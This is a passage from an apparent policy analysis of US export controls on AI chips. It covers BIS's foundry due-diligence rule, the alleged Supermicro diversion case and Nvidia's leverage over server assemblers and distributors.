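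The companies then asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss the case. *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) describes the hearing on 19 May 2026. Tom Melsheimer, for Texas Instruments, argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' chips were in the weapons that hurt them, or had got there through misconduct. Ashley Aull, for Intel, argued that federal export law preempts state-law claims on the subject. The companies also said that the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that war suspends the deadline, that the case does not affect foreign policy, and that companies are already supposed to know their customers and look for red flags under federal rules. When Fitzwater asked how a court would know what ordinary care was, one of them cited "expert testimony and common sense."

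Causation looks like the plaintiffs' hardest problem. A Russian missile contains chips from many manufacturers, and an explosion may leave little to examine. To connect a company's conduct to an injury, the plaintiffs would ideally trace a particular part from the wreckage back to a distributor and then to a customer that the company should have refused. Trace requests are meant to obtain this information, and the companies hold much of it. Federal law is also a problem for the plaintiffs, because they use the export rules to show what a careful company would do, and this makes it harder to argue that the case has little to do with federal export policy.

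Fitzwater said at the hearing that he would rule in the coming weeks. If he lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs will probably be able to demand internal records, including any BIS warnings about particular customers and records of what the companies did next. Such a ruling would not establish that the companies were at fault.

Other victims have since brought a similar case against Ubiquiti, which makes network equipment. Ukrainian civilians and bereaved families sued the company in federal court in Manhattan in August 2026, alleging that its long-range wireless links were a key part of Russia's drone operations, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*. Lawyers at Littler think more suits against technology companies may follow (*Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*).

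## The foundry rule and proposals to extend such duties to chip designers

BIS has let chip companies decide how closely to check their distributors, but it no longer gives foundries that freedom with their customers. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, a foundry must treat an advanced chip as controlled until a source that BIS trusts vouches for it.

The rule followed a large evasion. According to John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, the Chinese technology company Huawei used a front company called Sophgo to get millions of AI chip dies (bare pieces of silicon before packaging) from TSMC in 2023 and 2024.

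### How the presumption works

Until 2025, foundries relied on a red flag introduced in October 2023 for designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory packaged with the processor. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, BIS (2025) explained that this was not enough because some chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the control limits. A customer could also order modest dies and have another firm package them into a more powerful chip. The customer's contract might also forbid the foundry to analyse the design file.

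The new rule changes the starting point. It covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, which include many ordinary phone and laptop processors. When a foundry or packaging firm wants to export one, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres and meet every licence requirement for such chips. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer is "approved" or "authorized".
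2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging firms does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

**Approved designers** are companies that a committee of US agencies has vetted. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla. A foundry may rely on what an approved designer tells it about a chip's performance. An approved designer's AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, still need a licence wherever the rules require one.

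**Authorised designers** have not been through that vetting. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or a country that BIS considers low-risk, and no parent company in China. In return, the foundry reports to BIS every quarter on who they are, which chips they bought and how many. It also submits a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions, including whether the company lacks a website, whether the order is too big for a company of its size, whether its senior engineers overlap with those of a firm on a US restricted list, and whether a company in an unrelated country is paying. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag.

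BIS meant this second status to be temporary. After 31 December 2026, a designer can hold it for only 180 days while BIS considers the designer's application for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed that date from 13 April.

### An order from an unknown designer

Suppose that in 2025 a two-year-old company in Singapore asks a Taiwanese foundry to make a chip for video equipment and send the bare dies to a packaging firm in Singapore that is not on the approved list. Each die measures 150 square millimetres, and the foundry's process fits about 140 million transistors into a square millimetre. BIS tells foundries to multiply the two figures, which gives 21 billion transistors per die.

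The company is not an approved designer, and Singapore is not among the places whose designers can be authorised. Neither the foundry nor an approved firm is doing the packaging. So the presumption stands, and the foundry must get a licence or turn down the order. It does not have to work out whether the company is lying about the video equipment.

If the customer agrees to use an approved packaging firm, that firm can attest that the finished chip has 21 billion transistors, and the foundry can ship the dies without a licence. If the customer plans to put two dies in each package, the total is 42 billion and the foundry needs a licence. This is how the rule deals with customers who order small dies and combine them later.

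If the same company had been headquartered in Taiwan, it could have been authorised, and no transistor limit would have applied. The foundry would have filled in the form, sent its quarterly report and relied on the company's own account of the chip. Under the rule, stopping a front company in Taiwan with a well-hidden Chinese owner depends on the same kind of customer checks that distributors are supposed to make.

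### Whether the rule was in force

For about eighteen months it was unclear whether foundries had to obey the foundry rule. The Biden administration had issued it within days of the AI Diffusion Rule, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two as working in tandem. The foundry rule determined which chips counted as controlled, and the Diffusion Rule required a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world. Once BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that it no longer needed a licence to ship dies to an unknown designer outside China, even if the dies were presumed to be controlled.

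BIS acted as if the foundry rule still applied when it amended the deadline in April 2026. Its May 2026 guidance settled a similar doubt about Chinese-owned buyers abroad, but not the doubt about the foundry rule. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) published a letter in which Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that the rule still applied. He wrote that many companies already seemed to think it did, but that the view that it had lapsed would be "highly damaging" if the industry adopted it, and could shield companies from later enforcement.

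Moolenaar suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming that foundries still needed licences worldwide, or formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packaging firms.

In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule and tightened the presumption. Lee Hyung-doo, in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reported (2026) that the two transistor-count routes are now closed to designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or with an ultimate parent there, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers are left with only approved or authorised status. The Singaporean company in the example could no longer solve its problem by choosing a better packaging firm. It would need approval, or the foundry would need a licence.

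Moolenaar probably did not get everything he wanted. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that BIS rescinded the worldwide licence requirement, and it describes the tighter presumption as covering designers in places already subject to a licence requirement. Elsewhere, a foundry may have to presume that a chip is controlled but still not need a licence to ship it.

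### What would carry over to a designer

None of this applies when Nvidia sells chips to a server assembler, because the presumption covers only foundries and packaging firms. BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packager. The rule lets foundries trust what the big designers tell them about their chips. Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, AMD and Intel were all on the first approved list, four months after Senate staff had criticised their checks on distributors. BIS evidently cared more about whether these companies would describe their chips honestly than about how well they checked distributors.

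The most useful feature of the foundry rule to copy would be its use of a default presumption. A similar rule for designers could require them to presume that a large order is bound for China unless the end user is on an approved list or a vetted firm attests to where the servers will be installed. A distributor that would not name its customers would then lose the sale, and BIS would not have to prove that anyone knew the chips were going to China. At present, such a distributor may still make the sale unless some other fact raises a red flag.

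BIS's reason for choosing foundries also applies to designers. Only a few foundries can make advanced chips, so BIS could require them to report and to verify a much larger number of customers. There are also only a few AI chip designers, and they have many distributors and resellers. The vetting form would need little rewriting, since most of its questions would suit a distributor as well as a chip start-up.

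The foundry rule relies on physical facts that companies can measure before a chip leaves. A foundry knows which process it used and how big the die is, and a packaging firm knows how many dies went into the package. A chip designer can't measure where a server will be in six months, because that depends on what someone else decides to do with it. A distributor's attestation about an end user is only a promise, so a foundry-style rule for designers would do little against forged paperwork.

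The existing rule gives BIS one possible source of leverage over designers. BIS can suspend or revoke approved status "entirely or in part", and one of its criteria is the company's ability to guard against diversion. Approval has commercial value because one of BIS's licence exceptions covers only chips designed by an approved or authorised company. The exception lets firms ship AI chips without individual licences to private companies outside China that develop, produce or store them. In principle, BIS could threaten Nvidia's approved status if it supplied a careless distributor. Removing that status altogether would disrupt supply to the American companies that BIS wants to have the chips, so the threat would be hard to believe. A partial suspension would be more credible, although BIS would be stretching the criteria, which do not mention distributors.

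The November 2026 rule places duties closer to the seller. It requires a licence when the exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS states that, to comply, chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns them. This duty still falls on whoever ships the goods, which for servers is often the assembler.

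### Checks as the price of a licence

BIS can also get companies to do checks by refusing licenses to those that don't. Until January 2026, it presumed it would deny applications to sell Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for applicants that certify a long list of facts.

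Several of the requirements concern the customer. The applicant must give BIS the final recipient's procedures for screening people who use the chips remotely. The applicant must also describe the physical security at the site and list any intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose parent companies are there. If the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that no model trained on the chips will go to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

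To protect American buyers, the terms also say that sales to China may not delay US orders and that, for each product, the computing power sold there may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. To guard against false descriptions of the product, an independent American laboratory must test, in the United States, a sample from every shipment. An application with neither the certification nor a commitment to supply it before export goes back to the presumption of denial.

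BIS can get information far more easily by making it a condition of a licence than by asking for it. Texas Instruments could reply to trace requests without sending any findings and keep selling, but an H200 seller that cannot say who will use the chips will probably not get a licence. BIS does not have to show that the seller ignored a warning sign, and it says it will routinely check what applicants certify.

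The January terms do not require anyone to drop an intermediary. They mostly concern the final recipient, and a distributor's poor record matters only if the distributor takes part in the sale. BIS could refuse a designer's licence applications until the designer stopped supplying a named firm. But such conditions affect only companies that apply for licences, which smugglers do not do. Most of the diverted chips were first sold in transactions that needed no licence at the time, or seemed not to. BIS gained more opportunities to set terms in November 2026, when it began requiring licences for most sales to five more countries.

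### The proposals before Congress and BIS

Most of the proposals would give BIS more information. None of them, as described here, would require a designer to stop supplying a distributor because its checks are poor.

| Proposal | Progress | Main duty | Must a designer drop an intermediary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of large transfers | BIS has adopted parts of the idea | Sellers report large sales | No |
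| Rewards for whistleblowers | Senators introduced a bill in 2025 | BIS pays for useful tips | No |
| Moolenaar's requests | BIS met them partly in November 2026 | Foundries check designers | No |
| Chip Security Act | Members introduced it in both chambers in May 2025 | Sellers fit location checks and report diversion | No |
| AI Overwatch Act | A House committee approved it in January 2026 | Congress reviews certain exports | No, but Congress could block a sale |

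The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of the three bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A notification rule would require sellers to tell BIS whenever a large consignment of AI chips changed hands. The foundry rule's quarterly reports do this at the start of the chain. Further down the chain, the November 2026 rule lets companies that ship chips to American-owned buyers in the five newly covered countries avoid the licence requirement only if they report the shipments. The biggest gap is resale inside a single country, where an export rule may never apply. If distributors had to report those sales too, BIS could see a reseller's purchases jump before the chips disappeared, but it would need staff to read the reports.

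**Whistleblower rewards** would help expose dishonest distributors, whose own reports will be false. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay informants a share of the fines that result from their tips. A warehouse worker who has relabelled servers, for example, knows more about it than Nvidia does. The chip designer would have no new duty unless BIS passed the information on in a red flag letter.

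The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Companies with permission to export them would have to tell BIS if they got credible information that a chip had been moved, diverted or tampered with. One way to check location is to send the chip a coded request from a server in a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower, so the true distance is usually much shorter. Like the foundry's transistor count, this would give the designer physical evidence that the buyer cannot easily fake. Because the evidence would come only after the sale, it could not prevent a first diversion, but it could show which distributor's chips repeatedly end up in the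 wrong place.

Representative Brian Mast's AI Overwatch Act would treat certain chip sales to China and other adversaries somewhat like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing them, and Congress could block the sales. The bill mainly concerns how freely the government should license sales to China, and has little to do with intermediaries who never apply for a licence.

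### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) is the fullest statement of the industry's case against compulsory checks. The association, whose members account for nearly all US chip revenue, argued that the foundry rule covered far too many harmless products. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, a foundry's own test chips, and small shared batches of several customers' prototypes. These requests are reasonable, and exempting a test chip that returns to the foundry would pose little security risk. Exempting dies with few transistors is riskier if the customer can later combine several, and the association offered to exclude chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory from the exemption.

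It also pointed out that the foundry must sometimes hold the packaging firm's attestation before it ships the dies, so the packaging firm has to vouch for a product that does not exist yet and can only describe the planned design. A designer would face a worse problem, because it would need assurances about a data centre months before the servers arrived. BIS could reduce the problem by asking for a second confirmation after installation, which would cost more but give BIS more information.

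The broadest objection is that strict rules drive customers to foreign suppliers. The association put overseas sales at roughly 70% of industry revenue and warned that foreign companies were designing American technology out of their products. BIS answered that most designers could continue without a licence under the foundry rule, since the low-risk countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue. It expected only 375 more licence applications a year. The November 2026 changes are harder on small designers in Southeast Asia, and Lee reported concern that South Korean foundries and packaging firms will suffer too.

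The argument about foreign rivals is weaker for AI chips than for the cheap components in Russian missiles. BIS considers it extremely difficult to make chips above its limits without American technology, so a foreign designer that uses a leading foundry falls under the same controls. Huawei is an exception, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend chips could break US export rules, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. A distributor that Nvidia turned away would have few other places to buy comparable chips in quantity, apart from another Nvidia distributor.

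## Supermicro: a designer's leverage over a server assembler

Companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips would find them as hard to replace as distributors would. Supermicro, a California firm, is one of the largest of these companies. Federal prosecutors allege that one of its co-founders and two associates arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of its servers in 2024 and 2025 to a customer in Southeast Asia that acted as a front, and that many of the servers went on to China. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

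About fifteen months before the charges, Nvidia had asked Supermicro to check its customers. Losing Nvidia as a supplier would have badly hurt Supermicro, so if pressure from a designer can make any intermediary careful, it should have worked in this case.

### The spot checks of 2024

In late 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into how its products had reached China over the previous year. Nvidia then asked large buyers such as Supermicro and Dell to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia. The Information first reported this, and Business Standard carried Reuters' account, *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up*.

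Nvidia had a sensible reason to pass the request on. Supermicro knew which companies in Malaysia or Singapore had bought its servers, and Nvidia often did not. But this left the checking to Supermicro, which had made the sales and wanted to make more.

Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had got past recent inspections by Supermicro. Some customers had copied the serial numbers from servers they had bought onto other machines, so an inspector checking against a list would find every number. Some smugglers had also changed the serial numbers in the operating system, which would fool an inspector who checked the number on screen. These accounts suggest that Supermicro was relying on identifiers that a customer could copy or change, though they do not show how many other smugglers failed.

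Dell said it would take action against partners who broke export rules, "up to and including termination". Nvidia said grey-market resales would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". The investigations that follow such resales are a burden, but Nvidia receives the full price when it first sells a chip, wherever the chip ends up.

### How the alleged scheme got past the checks

The first indictment, unsealed in Manhattan on 19 March 2026, named three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

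The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. On this account, the shipment to Taiwan was an ordinary export by Supermicro to itself, and Nvidia exported nothing.

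Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of American-built servers, about a fifth of the alleged $2.5 billion, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from the indictment: "Let us run fast before May 13!" The defendants may have been trying to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing scheme, which was due to take effect on 15 May.

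A jump of that size is one of the warning signs BIS tells sellers to look for, and Supermicro's compliance team did become suspicious as Company-1's orders grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, describes shipment holds and audits that the defendants allegedly undermined. The table combines that account with the Justice Department's and with details from EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

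| Check | Who made it | How it allegedly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on shipments to Company-1 | Supermicro's compliance team | Liaw and Chang took steps to remove them |
| Evidence of data-centre space | Supermicro's compliance team | Chang helped produce false leases |
| Warehouse audit, August 2025 | Supermicro's compliance team | The team recorded 2,107 servers after seeing non-working dummies |
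| Inspection, December 2025 | Commerce Department | Sun and another broker relabelled dummies, and Sun posed as a law firm's assistant |

According to the indictment, surveillance cameras recorded the men using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and fix them to the dummies. Chang had also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. KEYT reports that one of the company's auditors received photos and videos of the staged servers while he was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the front customer.

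Finding the servers in a warehouse should have worried the auditors even if the servers had been real. A firm that had spent billions of dollars on AI servers would normally want them running as soon as possible, because a stored server earns nothing and loses value each time Nvidia releases a faster chip. A delay can have innocent causes, such as a late power connection, but a seller could ask for proof.

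A better inspection would be fairly easy to design. A dummy server cannot run a program, so an inspector could pick servers at random and ask to see them run one. The inspector could also verify the identity of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips using a cryptographic key they hold, so a copied label would not be enough to pass. Nvidia could check the chips against its sales to Supermicro, and Supermicro could check them against its sales to the customer. These inspections would work much better if the inspectors did not report to the sales staff.

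The compliance team seems to have asked many of the right questions. If the allegations are true, it failed because a director of the company and the head of its Taiwan office were helping the customer answer them. Pressure from a supplier could have given Supermicro a reason to protect the team from senior staff, but that pressure could not have done much good while the people receiving it could lift the holds.

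### A guilty plea, a denial and the cases in Taiwan

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). His agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge is due to sentence him in September 2027.

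Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. The court had set a trial for 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes now gives Liaw's next court date as 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he remains at large in Taiwan. Sun's plea does not prove what either man knew, and a defence lawyer can argue that a cooperating witness has a reason to please the prosecution.

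On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new indictment of Liaw and Chang that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes the alleged diversion as partly for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed through a Japanese front company. Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and that Megaspeed was never its customer.

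In a separate case, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people on 24 August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro staff, over exports of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 servers reached China, allegedly 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan.

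The Nvidia manager, whom the report identifies only by the family name Chang, is not Supermicro's Steven Chang. Taiwanese prosecutors call him the "key figure" responsible for authorising the release of the chips. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations.

If prosecutors have described the Nvidia manager's role correctly, he had to approve the release of chips in at least some sales, so Nvidia could refuse a suspicious deal without dropping the assembler that brought it. But that power also gives smugglers a reason to seek the manager's help.

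The prosecutors' document also states that company staff must visit the client for sales of more than eight high-end servers. The Japanese route carried exactly eight. That may be a coincidence, but a smuggler who knows any fixed threshold can avoid a visit by keeping each order within it. Applying the threshold to each buyer's total orders over a year, including those from firms with the same owners, would close the most obvious gap.

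### What Nvidia can withhold from an assembler

Nvidia's strongest lever is allocation, its choice of who gets scarce chips and when. It can also withhold other help that makes an assembler's servers easier to sell.

| What Nvidia can withhold | Cost to the assembler | Why the threat is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | It loses sales almost at once | Honest customers wait for servers too |
| Early access to new designs | Its rivals start selling first | The loss comes only with the next generation |
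| Certification of its servers | Cautious companies may buy elsewhere | Large cloud companies can test servers themselves |
| Software | It loses sales of Nvidia's paid programs | Users can get Nvidia's basic software directly |
| Technical support | It takes longer to fix faults | The faults hurt its customers |

Supermicro depends heavily on Nvidia's chips. In August 2024 it told investors that AI servers built on graphics processors brought in more than 70% of its revenue in the latest quarter. Some of those servers used AMD's chips, so the share that depended on Nvidia was somewhat lower. Supermicro could sell more AMD systems if Nvidia cut it off, but its customers have written much of their software for Nvidia's chips, and many would probably buy Nvidia servers from Dell instead.

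Nvidia needs assemblers too, because they have the factories and design the power supply and cooling that turn chips into machines a data centre can use. Nvidia also benefits from having several assemblers, since each would have more bargaining power if there were fewer. Still, Nvidia can replace any one of them more easily than an assembler can replace Nvidia. When chips are scarce, another assembler will buy any that Supermicro does not get, so Nvidia loses little revenue. Dropping Supermicro would cost Nvidia more when it had chips to spare.

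The alleged front customer, Company-1, also mattered more to Supermicro than to Nvidia. Its purchases averaged about $1.25 billion a year, which is nearly 6% of Supermicro's revenue of roughly $22 billion in the year to June 2025, but only about 1% of Nvidia's roughly $130 billion in the year to January 2025. Even the 1% figure overstates what Nvidia received, because part of each server's price goes to the assembler and to makers of other parts. Losing the account would have hurt a Supermicro sales team far more than it would have hurt Nvidia.

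Refusing support to the final user gives a designer less leverage than any of these. After the charges in March, Nvidia said it provides no service or support for diverted systems, CRN reported in *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. That lowers the value of a smuggled server, since nobody will honour the warranty. Chinese buyers have still paid well above the manufacturer's price for such servers, so they seem willing to accept the risk.

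### What changed after the charges

There is no public sign that Nvidia cut Supermicro's supply as punishment after March 2026. When Sun pleaded guilty in October, Supermicro referred reporters to earlier statements that the case had not affected its business operations. It could hardly have said this if Nvidia, its main supplier, had sharply reduced deliveries. A small cut might have gone unnoticed, because outsiders don't know how many chips Supermicro expected. Nvidia's halt on shipments around the licence rule of November 2026 covered Dell as well as Supermicro, so it does not look like a penalty for the charges.

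Nvidia added checks instead. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) links the new measures directly to the investigations. Nvidia has also introduced an approved-buyer list in Asia. On 30 November it announced that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes. Reporting to the board could help if sales managers resist a hold, as allegedly happened at Supermicro.

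On the day of the indictment, Supermicro put the two employees charged on leave and stopped working with Sun, who was also charged, according to its own statement (Supermicro (2026)). Liaw soon left the board. The company named Deanna Luna acting chief compliance officer, and its independent directors opened an investigation with the help of a law firm and a consultancy. Prosecutors, shareholders and customers were watching by then, so it is hard to tell whether Nvidia's leverage played any part.

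Supermicro says that investigation found no sales of controlled products to known restricted parties, according to a statement quoted in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* (Ehsan, 2026). This finding is narrow because it doesn't rule out sales to front companies, which are useful to smugglers mainly because they are not on any restricted list. It would be more useful for Nvidia to ask how many of the servers sold to Company-1 anyone can now find.

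Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wanted the government to force a larger change. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they asked the Commerce Department to pause and review licences for Nvidia's advanced chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They wanted officials to verify end users in person before renewing any licence. They also proposed that future licences for such intermediaries include auditable commitments about the end user and be revoked automatically if a breach is proven.

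The senators argued that Nvidia's due-diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced". They are right that Nvidia cannot ignore a red flag about a sale just because Supermicro has promised to check the customer. But Nvidia was usually not the exporter, so a case against it would probably depend on what it knew about particular sales. Press reports that Supermicro's inspections were failing would help show that Nvidia knew of the general problem, though that may not be enough.

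The letter's criticism of Nvidia's public statements is harder to rebut. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that customers monitored themselves carefully. Prosecutors say the $510 million burst of shipments ended that month, and the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia about diversion five months earlier. Huang may not have known about those shipments, but relying on customers to monitor themselves was already doubtful.

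### What research on unauthorised resale suggests

Makers of many products have trouble with grey markets, in which dealers sell genuine goods through channels the maker has not approved. Marketing researchers have studied why makers often tolerate grey markets and what kinds of punishment reduce them.

*Managing Gray Markets Through Tolerance of Violations* (Bergen, Heide and Dutta, 1998) addresses the first question using transaction-cost economics, which studies what it costs firms to make and enforce agreements. In this view, a maker can reasonably tolerate violations because finding and proving them costs money, and punishing a dealer may damage an otherwise valuable relationship.

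The argument probably applies more strongly to AI chips. In an ordinary grey market, cheap imports undercut the maker's own dealers, so the maker has a commercial reason to stop them. But a chip that goes to China after a full-price sale in Singapore takes little business from Nvidia if Nvidia is barred from selling that chip in China. Most of the harm is to US security policy, so without legal risk or official pressure, a chip designer would have less reason to enforce its rules than a perfume maker has. However, AI servers are expensive and fairly few, so tracking each one costs much less relative to its price.

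Antia, Bergen, Dutta and Fisher addressed the second question in *How Does Enforcement Deter Gray Market Incidence?* (2006). They separated the severity, certainty and speed of punishment. Severity alone did not reduce grey-market sales. Enforcement worked when makers combined these features, so that dealers expected to receive a serious penalty.

At the lower markup seen in Chinese resale deals, a reseller gains about $28 million, before expenses, from diverting a $100 million order. Suppose the chip designer has a one-in-four chance of detecting the diversion and would then cut the reseller off for good. The reseller's expected loss exceeds its gain only if future supply is worth more than $112 million in profit to the reseller, since a quarter of $112 million is $28 million. If the chance of detection rises to one in two, that threshold falls to $56 million.

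Delay weakens the threat of a cutoff. If the reseller can complete four such orders before the designer finds out, it gains $112 million. With a one-in-four chance of being cut off, its future supply would have to be worth $448 million to deter it. The designer cannot threaten anything worse than stopping all supply, so once it has made that threat, it can only increase deterrence by finding diversion more often or acting on it sooner.

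The Supermicro case fits this reasoning, with some reservations. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison, but the alleged scheme began around October 2023 and the first charges came almost two and a half years later. According to Fortune, an executive sent Liaw a news story in March 2025 about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. He replied with sobbing-face emojis and, prosecutors say, continued the scheme.

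These messages suggest that news of other people's arrests made the group worried and more secretive but did not stop it. However, the messages come from an indictment, and prosecutors choose the ones that help their case. People who read the same news and gave up smuggling would not appear in an indictment, so the case cannot show how often the threat of punishment deters smuggling.

The research also treats the dealer roughly as a single decision-maker, but a large company has many. Losing Nvidia's supply would have been disastrous for Supermicro, with losses far greater than any profit from Company-1. But the people who allegedly ran the scheme were weighing their own gains against their own chance of getting caught. A threat to the company deters such people only if the company monitors them. Nvidia therefore has a reason to care who inside an assembler can lift a hold on a shipment.

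### Whether Nvidia should have dropped Supermicro

The best argument for dropping Supermicro is that the people charged were senior. Liaw sat on the board, and he and Chang could allegedly get round the company's own controls. Fortune reports that Supermicro had broken export rules before, in a matter involving Iran, and Liaw had resigned in 2018 after governance failures before joining the board in 2023. Shareholders would have more reason to question his return to the board if they expected a failure like this to get the company cut off.

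A company also benefits from sales that its staff make improperly. Supermicro received the revenue from Company-1, and the longer the alleged scheme lasted, the better the company's sales figures looked. If Supermicro loses only the individuals involved, other assemblers may conclude that they can keep weak controls without serious consequences. Rybicki, an outside expert quoted by Fortune, said that compliance failures on this scale can be "fatal for a company". They are more likely to be fatal if customers and suppliers react without waiting for a court.

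Supermicro says it was a victim. Chief executive Charles Liang wrote to stakeholders that the men had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team (Supermicro). The dummy servers partly support him, since there would be no reason to build thousands of fake machines to deceive people who already knew about the scheme, but they don't establish what other managers knew. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had been unaware of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

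A cut-off would also have hurt many people uninvolved in the scheme, including Supermicro's factory workers and American customers waiting for servers. It might not have stopped much smuggling either. Brokers with cash and a plausible front company could have taken their orders to another assembler, and servers with Dell and Asus logos had already been offered for sale in China.

Cutting off an assembler could also discourage others from reporting suspicious customers and staff, which Nvidia and BIS both need them to do. Supermicro says that its cooperation with the authorities in Taiwan led to the arrests of its two former employees there. If an assembler loses all Nvidia supply after finding a smuggler on its staff, the next compliance officer to find one will face strong pressure to say nothing. A designer could reduce this problem by promising to treat firms that report themselves more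 leniently than firms that wait for an indictment.

A complete cut-off in March 2026 would probably have been a mistake, because the alleged scheme was over, the men were leaving, and Supermicro had started to investigate. It would have been easier to defend withholding only the chips for servers going to resellers and young cloud companies in Southeast Asia until Supermicro accounted for the servers it had already sold them. Nvidia could also have required that only compliance staff be able to lift a hold, and that inspectors test working machines. These measures would have stopped the sales that produced the problem while letting Supermicro keep most of its business.

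Nvidia had a better opportunity in December 2024, when it had just asked for the spot checks and smugglers were telling reporters how they had beaten them. It could have made supply for the region depend on better inspections without proof against anyone at Supermicro, and this would have cost it very little while chips were scarce. The change would also have come about four months before the largest shipments that prosecutors describe. Liaw and Chang might still have found a way round the new inspections, but they would have needed more than copied stickers and a warehouse full of dummies.

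## Megaspeed: a refused customer that kept receiving chips

Nvidia eventually cut off one large customer in Southeast Asia, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. It says it stopped all sales and shipments in June 2025. But that November, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million in total, into Malaysia. Bloomberg found the imports in Malaysian trade records, and Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) summarises its findings.

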